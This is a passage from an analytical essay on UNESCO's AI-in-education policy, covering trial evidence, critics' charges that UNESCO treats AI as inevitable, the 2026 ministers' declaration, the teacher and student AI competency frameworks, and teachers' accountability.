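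The trial also did not test AI without teachers. The schools had computer labs, and a trained teacher supervised every session. This supports Tawil and Miao's view that technology does not work alone. But the programme was cheap, and pupils seem to have gained from it while the shortage continued, which counts against a strict rule of paying for everything else first. Since the teachers did not teach the material, someone who knows less English might be able to supervise, though nobody tried this in Benin City. An earlier trial in Ghana, which De Simone and colleagues review, comes closer to testing AI without a teacher. Pupils there used an AI mathematics tutor on a phone by themselves for one hour a week, and improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils without it.

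The Nigerian results also support the worry about inequality. Pupils at every level gained, but those with better marks and those from better-off homes gained more, perhaps because some of the poorest were using a computer for almost the first time. Girls gained more than boys, though this may be due to one girls' school that was doing badly before the trial.

### The evidence by late 2026

Tawil and Miao wrote that there was "very little robust evidence" that AI was effective in education. This was fair for generative AI, since the Nigerian programme did not begin until June 2024, but too sweeping for adaptive software, which adjusts exercises to the pupil, sometimes using AI. De Simone and colleagues list experiments with positive results in several countries. In India, an after-school programme using adaptive software raised mathematics scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a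 half months. In El Salvador, adaptive software worked in classes with pupils of very mixed ability and poorly qualified teachers.

The statement is now out of date for generative AI too, where "inconsistent" would describe the evidence better than "little". Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, in *Refusing Educational Technology*, cite a 2026 review from Stanford University for the view that research does not consistently show a benefit to learning. In her foreword to UNESCO's essay collection *AI and the future of education* (2025), Stefania Giannini writes of "mixed results". Tawil and Miao ask ministries to compare AI with another use of the same money, and the trials in Nigeria, Ghana and Turkey still do not provide that comparison.

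### The criticism that UNESCO takes AI for granted

Other critics think UNESCO is too friendly to AI. Jin and Wang, two doctoral researchers at Edinburgh, argue in their blog post *Resisting the ‘AI gospel’* that UNESCO's texts of 2019, 2021 and 2023 helped make the rise of AI in education seem inevitable. They describe three articles of faith: that AI makes learning easier and more personal, that it reduces inequality, and that it will empower teachers and never replace them. They reply to the third that some of the work AI takes over may look redundant but be essential to teaching.

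Miao and Holmes had already made that last point in 2021, in their passage on marking essays. The charge of inevitability is harder to answer. Jin and Wang do not analyse particular passages, but some in the 2024 article would support the charge. Tawil and Miao call digital technology increasingly "an essential condition" for ensuring the right to education. Their plan for "digital open schools" has three stages of progress, starting with access to general technologies and ending with "AI-powered pervasive online and mobile applications". On this plan, a country that stops at the first stage because radio and printed books serve it well would look as if it had not finished developing its system, although elsewhere Tawil and Miao recommend cheap technology over the newest.

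UNESCO has also published the opposite view. Its 2025 collection includes an essay by the linguist Emily Bender titled "We do not have to accept AI (much less GenAI) as inevitable in education". UNESCO lists Miao among its reviewers, but this does not show that he agreed with her. The dispute has since moved to UNESCO's later documents. Susan Robertson and Michele Martini's *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026) asks whether UNESCO's AI competency frameworks put real safeguards in place or simply encourage more use of AI. It was published on the website of Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions.

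Shah and colleagues go further and criticise "critical optimism", the view that technology has done real harm but will do good with the right safeguards. They mention neither UNESCO nor Miao, but the description fits the 2024 article well. They ask why AI should be different, after a century in which schools were promised great things from film, radio, computers and online courses and mostly got little. They also argue that if even the critics remain committed to AI, its promoters have no reason to slow down.

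They want schools to treat refusal as a normal option when a technology is likely to do more harm than good. Teachers can teach pupils that not using a tool is legitimate. They can also sidestep an order to use one. A group of American teachers did this when their district sent them to training sponsored by an AI company, by working with researchers to find out whether the product solved any problem they had. School leaders can delay a large contract, run a small pilot or demand independent research first.

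Miao's texts address part of this. A validation process makes sense only if some products can fail it, and in 2023 he and Holmes asked governments to prevent uses of AI that deprive learners of the chance to think for themselves. The measures Shah and colleagues propose for school leaders are close to what Tawil and Miao want from ministries. The main difference is that Tawil and Miao leave the power to reject a product to public authorities and give none to a teacher who thinks an approved product is harming a class.

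Refusing a chatbot also does more harm in some places than in others. Shah and colleagues write mainly about American schools, where a pupil whose school turns one down will usually still have a teacher. Where there is no teacher, refusing may leave the pupil with no help. Shah and colleagues do leave room for small pilots, though, and the Nigerian programme was one.

### The ministers' declaration of September 2026

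In September 2026, ministers and representatives of 23 countries adopted a declaration at UNESCO's Digital Learning Week on safeguarding education as a common good in the age of AI. *China Education Daily* (2026) lists its eight priorities. Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026) counts 25 signatories to what appears to be the same declaration, including Brazil, Britain, Egypt and Honduras, and reports that they believe AI can improve education.

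Several of the priorities address problems that Tawil and Miao had raised, some more specifically. The signatories want AI systems that outsiders can audit and data that schools can move to another product, which would reduce dependence on one company. They want teacher training to come before the use of AI. They also aim to assess a system's full cost before adopting it, including connections, equipment, local adaptation, training, exchange-rate risk and the cost of leaving. Many countries pay for software in dollars, so their bills rise when their currency falls against the dollar.

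The most important addition is the signatories' promise to strengthen their ability to evaluate and monitor AI systems in their schools after purchase, and to stop using them when necessary. This fills the gap that Tawil and Miao left, at least on paper, and gives ministries a way to refuse a system. But the signatories promise only to become able to withdraw a system, and they set no rule for when to do so. The newspaper's summary does not mention Miao, and the overlap with his article does not show that he had a part in the text, since others at UNESCO had been making similar arguments for years.

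UNESCO was still working on the details. In the same month, it published background papers for a consultation on subjects including AI procurement and total cost of ownership, and asked for replies by 15 October (Downes, 2026, *Global consultation on education in the age of AI*).

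## AI competencies and teachers' rights from 2024 to 2026

The ministers who signed the September 2026 declaration wanted teacher training to come before the use of AI. UNESCO had already set out what such training might contain. At its Digital Learning Week in 2024, it launched two AI competency frameworks, which list the values, knowledge and skills that people need to use and judge AI, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*. Miao wrote the one for teachers with Mutlu Cukurova of University College London, and the one for school students with Kelly Shiohira, a co-author of the 2022 forum report.

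Part of the motive was to give ministries an alternative to training from companies. Miao and Shiohira (2024), in *AI competency framework for students*, cite a survey of 190 countries that found only about 15 developing or teaching AI curricula in schools. They complain that company courses too often shape what counts as AI competency and mostly teach people to operate profit-driven platforms. However, UNESCO thanks TAL Education Group, a large Chinese tutoring business, for supporting their publication and for promoting AI's potential in education. The criticism of company courses suggests that TAL did not soften the text much, but an education company has an obvious interest in AI becoming a normal part of schooling.

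### What teachers should be able to do

The teachers' framework has five aspects, each at three levels called Acquire, Deepen and Create. Miao, in *Human-centred AI competency development*, the slides for his Hong Kong keynote of 15 May 2026, describes the first level as AI literacy for all teachers, the second as a goal for "master teachers" and the third as one for "expert teachers". In simpler words, the 15 competencies are roughly these:

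| Aspect | Acquire | Deepen | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Protect human agency | Keep people accountable | Take responsibility for AI's effects on society |
| Ethics of AI | Know the main principles | Use AI safely and legally | Help to write the rules |
| AI foundations and applications | Try out and test tools | Compare tools and examine the ethics of their design | Adapt tools and help to make new ones |
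| AI pedagogy | Plan lessons that use AI | Fit AI to what students need | Design new kinds of teaching |
| Professional development | Find gaps in one's own skills | Learn with colleagues, using data | Help to change the profession |

The first row turns the human-centred principle into training goals. At the first level, a teacher must be able to weigh the benefits, limits and risks of AI in her school, given her responsibilities. She should know the main steps in building and using an AI system, and where human decisions affect the result. She should also understand that relying too much on AI weakens thinking, and know basic ways to guard against this. For example, she might notice that she no longer knows what her pupils find difficult because software reads their essays.

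The second level is about human accountability. Teachers should be able to explain what can go wrong in school management, assessment or teaching when nobody answers for a decision made with AI. They should know that accountability is a legal obligation, understand how it relates to teachers' rights, and recognise when a tool does not provide for it. For example, if their school uses software to predict which pupils will fail, they should be able to ask who checks the predictions and who can overrule them.

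At the third level, which extends beyond the classroom, a teacher should understand why people's social and emotional well-being needs protection from commercially driven manipulation by AI. She should also be able to imagine a safe, inclusive and just society with AI, and accept her responsibilities as a citizen of it. These goals are much harder to assess than earlier ones, such as knowing who is legally responsible for a mark, because an examiner can hardly test whether a teacher has sincerely accepted social responsibility.

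The order of the levels is questionable. A teacher who uses AI to mark homework in her first week already has legal duties, but the goals on accountability and typical legal duties belong to the second level, which is for master teachers. Commercial manipulation appears only at the third level, although any teacher's pupils may be using a chatbot designed to keep them talking. A ministry that can afford to train most of its staff only to the first level should probably move these goals there.

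### What students should learn

The students' framework has 12 competencies across four aspects and three levels. Miao's slides describe the first level as literacy for all citizens, the second as what every student should master before leaving school, and the third as material for elective courses.

| Aspect | Understand | Apply | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | See that people lead and control AI | Know who must answer for its use | Act as a critical citizen |
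| Ethics of AI | Think through real dilemmas | Form safe and responsible habits | Build ethics into a design |
| AI techniques and applications | Learn how data and algorithms train a model | Program and work with data | Make and test a tool |
| AI system design | Decide whether a problem calls for AI | Plan how a system fits together | Criticise, improve or shut down a system |

Miao and Shiohira want students to get past the "misconception that AI is a solution to everything". Students should be able to decide when to use AI and when not to, which problems it can solve, and when it should be only one part of a wider solution. Miao and Shiohira thus want pupils to learn the argument against techno-solutionism that Miao and Tawil addressed to ministries. When deciding whether to use AI, students should also ask whether the damage that training and using it does to the climate is out of proportion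 to the expected benefits, and they should investigate ways to reduce that damage.

The goal of learning when AI should not be used comes under system design, as the first step in planning a system. A student working on it might conclude that a school needs a better timetable rather than a program to predict absences. Deciding whether to write an essay without a chatbot is a different skill, and most pupils will need it far more often. The goals on human agency are closer to this skill. But in the Turkish trial, students who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, so telling pupils about over-reliance may not be enough. They may also need to try similar tasks with and without AI and compare what they can do afterwards.

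The highest level in both frameworks is called Create. Miao and Shiohira want students to be "co-creators" of AI, which gives them more control than using whatever a company supplies. But it also means students progress by doing more with AI. A student who understands it well and decides to use it very little has no obvious way to reach the top level in techniques or system design. The goal about shutting a system down partly addresses this, but only a student who has learned to build one is likely to reach that goal. This partly supports Jin and Wang's complaint that UNESCO treats AI in education as inevitable.

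### The Hong Kong keynote

By May 2026, Miao was putting competency first. He wrote on one slide that "AI for education" is a "spillover effect" of AI competencies. In his view, people have to understand and control AI before it can improve teaching, and administrative or commercial hype without that competency is "anti-educational". He would presumably say the same of a ministry that buys an AI product because it looks modern, before checking whether anyone knows how to teach with it. The Nigerian trial suggests that this competency matters more in teachers than in learners, since some of the pupils were almost new to computers but worked under a trained teacher.

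On the same slide, Miao wrote that AI is "far from a sufficient maturity" and listed four things that are missing: safe foundation AI (probably the large general models on which companies build their products), specialised tools, skilled users and supporters, and social contracts. This is much more reasonable as a claim about whether AI is ready for schools than as a description of what AI can do in 2026, which would be badly out of date. A model that can prove new theorems may still give a child dangerous advice or do all her homework for her. Schools also need skilled teachers and agreed rules, which a more capable model does not supply.

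Miao's point about specialised tools is weaker, since the trials in Turkey and Nigeria relied on careful prompts rather than specialised models. A school may need a well-designed lesson and some preparation time more than a specialised model. The trials do not settle the question of safety, because neither tested what happens when a child uses a chatbot alone for months.

The phrase "AI-driven colonization" appears only as a label in a diagram of teachers, students and AI. In the same diagram, Miao describes AI as "a divisive intellectual infrastructure" and calls for "reclaiming intellectual sovereignty". He probably means something close to his and Holmes's 2023 warning about data-poor regions. But he gives no example in the slides, and "sovereignty" could mean anything from teaching in local languages to building national models. A country with its own model could still give its pupils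 a narrow range of views.

### The adoption figures and the survey

Miao reports that adoption of the frameworks has grown "from 7 to more than 50 countries", but he does not date the starting figure or list the countries. "Adoption" also seems to cover very different stages. On another slide, he counts more than 50 countries "developing or completing" national frameworks, while the University of Hong Kong credits him with helping "up to 50" to draft theirs. Egypt had endorsed a national framework for teachers by October 2025. Cambodia, which he also lists under adoption, had only started to develop one, with support from UNESCO and funding from the Global Partnership for Education.

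The figure is good evidence that governments are interested. UNESCO also held five regional seminars between April 2024 and December 2025, and Miao reports that more than 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries were trained. But he doesn't say how many teachers have since had training, or whether they teach any differently.

He also presents two surveys to support the content. In one, policy-makers and curriculum developers gave each of the five aspects of the teachers' framework between 18% and 21%, with 2% for "other". Such even shares could mean that respondents valued all five about equally or that most of them ticked every box.

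The other survey covered 1,178 higher-education teachers in 68 countries and was part of an effort to adapt the frameworks for universities. Ethical principles and safe use scored highest, at 97% each. Social responsibility scored 95.4%, human accountability 94.2%, human agency 92% and AI-assisted teaching 88.5%. Using AI for professional transformation scored lowest, at 80.1%. Miao also added competencies on using AI in research to the university version, and he gives two percentages for each of these without explaining the difference.

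The slides do not include the survey question, so 97% could be the share of teachers who called a competency important, the share who found it relevant to their job, or an average rating. Whatever the question was, the percentages do not show that the teachers have these skills or would give up other training to get them. Ethics may have scored high partly because few people would tell a UN agency that it does not matter. The survey averaged about 17 respondents per country, too few to support firm conclusions about any one country, and university teachers' answers cannot be assumed to apply to primary schools.

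### China as an example

Miao draws many of his examples from China, where he once helped to run policy on computers in schools. The national curriculum for grades 10 to 12 includes a module on the foundations of AI, and the 2022 curriculum for grades 1 to 9 includes AI and its place in society. In March 2025, Guangdong province published competency frameworks for students and teachers, along with guidelines for AI curricula. Beijing published its curriculum guidelines in June. Children there learn in grades 1 and 2 how AI imitates human behaviour, then move on to data, algorithms and machine learning. Most grades also cover questions about AI, humanity and society.

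The curricula are useful examples of how a school system can return to the same topic at increasing depth, but they are weaker evidence of results. Under the heading "How China produces AI talent?", Miao links school and university courses to an estimate that China produced 47% of the world's AI talent in 2022. But the curriculum for grades 1 to 9 appeared only in 2022, and Beijing's guidelines in 2025. The national "101 Plan" for university AI courses, apparently the "AI 101" in his slides, dates from 2024, according to *CLOUD*, a magazine from UNESCO-ICHEI, a UNESCO-affiliated centre in Shenzhen. None of these can explain the 2022 figure. The older high-school curriculum might have contributed, but so might university funding, the size of the population or strong mathematics teaching.

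The talent figures are also hard to reconcile with Miao's 2022 objection to treating education as a way to produce human resources for the economy. A country could score highly on this measure even if most of its pupils learned little about when to distrust a machine.

He also lists Chinese laws on data security and personal information, along with rules on synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, but says China still needs a way to validate AI for education. Beijing already has PolarisEDU, a test environment for educational language models. The laws address several of his worries about companies, but they also give the state considerable control over what a model can tell a pupil. The 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Miao and Shiohira want students to examine how AI affects the expression of "plural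 opinions". That should include the effects of government rules as well as commercial products, a point Miao's slides do not discuss.

### Teachers as "ethical gatekeepers"

In *The ex-machination of teacher education* (2026), Thomas Delahunty of Maynooth University and Audrey Bryan of Dublin City University argue that official documents on AI are turning teachers into "techno-pedagogues and ethical gatekeepers". They examine the teachers' framework together with two documents from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and place them in a longer history of corporate influence and data collection in schools since 1980. They use a method from the philosopher Michel Foucault, asking what historical conditions made an idea seem obvious.

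They object that discussion of ethics in teacher education is mostly about "ethical use", such as privacy, plagiarism and bias. Teachers learn to use AI properly but hardly discuss who wanted it in schools or why. They think this encourages compliance and makes AI look inevitable, and they want an ethics that allows for refusal. They also quote Henri Dieuzeide, who once ran UNESCO's work on educational technology and complained in 1982 of innovators who "propose solutions whose problems have yet to be invented". Miao and his co-authors made almost the same complaint about AI products in their report on the 2022 forum.

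Delahunty and Bryan study documents, so they cannot show how teachers respond to the training, and they say their method does not give definitive conclusions. The charge that ethics leaves out politics is also only partly fair to Miao, whose training goals include commercial manipulation and the debunking of hype. But "gatekeeper" describes much of the work in the teachers' framework well. Teachers are supposed to test tools, judge whether the tools suit their lessons, examine the ethics of their design and help write the rules. Some of this overlaps with the validation that Miao wants public authorities to carry out. A gatekeeper also needs the power to refuse a tool, but Miao does not give teachers that right anywhere in his slides.

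In a slide on putting the teachers' framework into practice, Miao wrote that teachers' competency is only a necessary condition for using AI well, and that teachers should not be held accountable for "building sufficient conditions beyond their duties". He argued that governments must regulate AI and make sure the tools are trustworthy. They should also weigh AI against other priorities before promoting it to teachers, many of whom are overloaded or have equipment too old to run it. On this view, a ministry could not blame teachers when an unsafe product or a broken connection spoils a lesson.

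That protection is important, but it does not go far enough, because it depends on what a teacher's duties are. In the same presentation, Miao says that these duties need adjusting and wants teachers to be "accountable designers and facilitators" of teaching with AI. Suppose a district orders a school to use a marking system, and the system gives a pupil an unfair grade. Under the rule of human accountability, somebody must answer for the grade, and the teacher is the easiest person to find. She may have had the training and foreseen the problem, but had no authority to stop using the system.

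To protect a teacher, a government would have to specify in writing who is responsible for what. The teacher could be responsible for how she uses an approved tool, while the provider and the authority that approved it are responsible for its faults. She would also need paid time for checking. If she thinks a tool is harming her pupils, she would need the right to stop using it, without being punished, until somebody has investigated. Miao's principle is compatible with these protections, but he does not spell them out.

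Teachers would still have to act as gatekeepers without the frameworks. Pupils bring work done with chatbots even to schools that have never bought an AI product, and their teachers have to decide what to do about it. Understanding how these tools work also helps teachers argue against one, provided that someone with the power to withdraw it has to listen.
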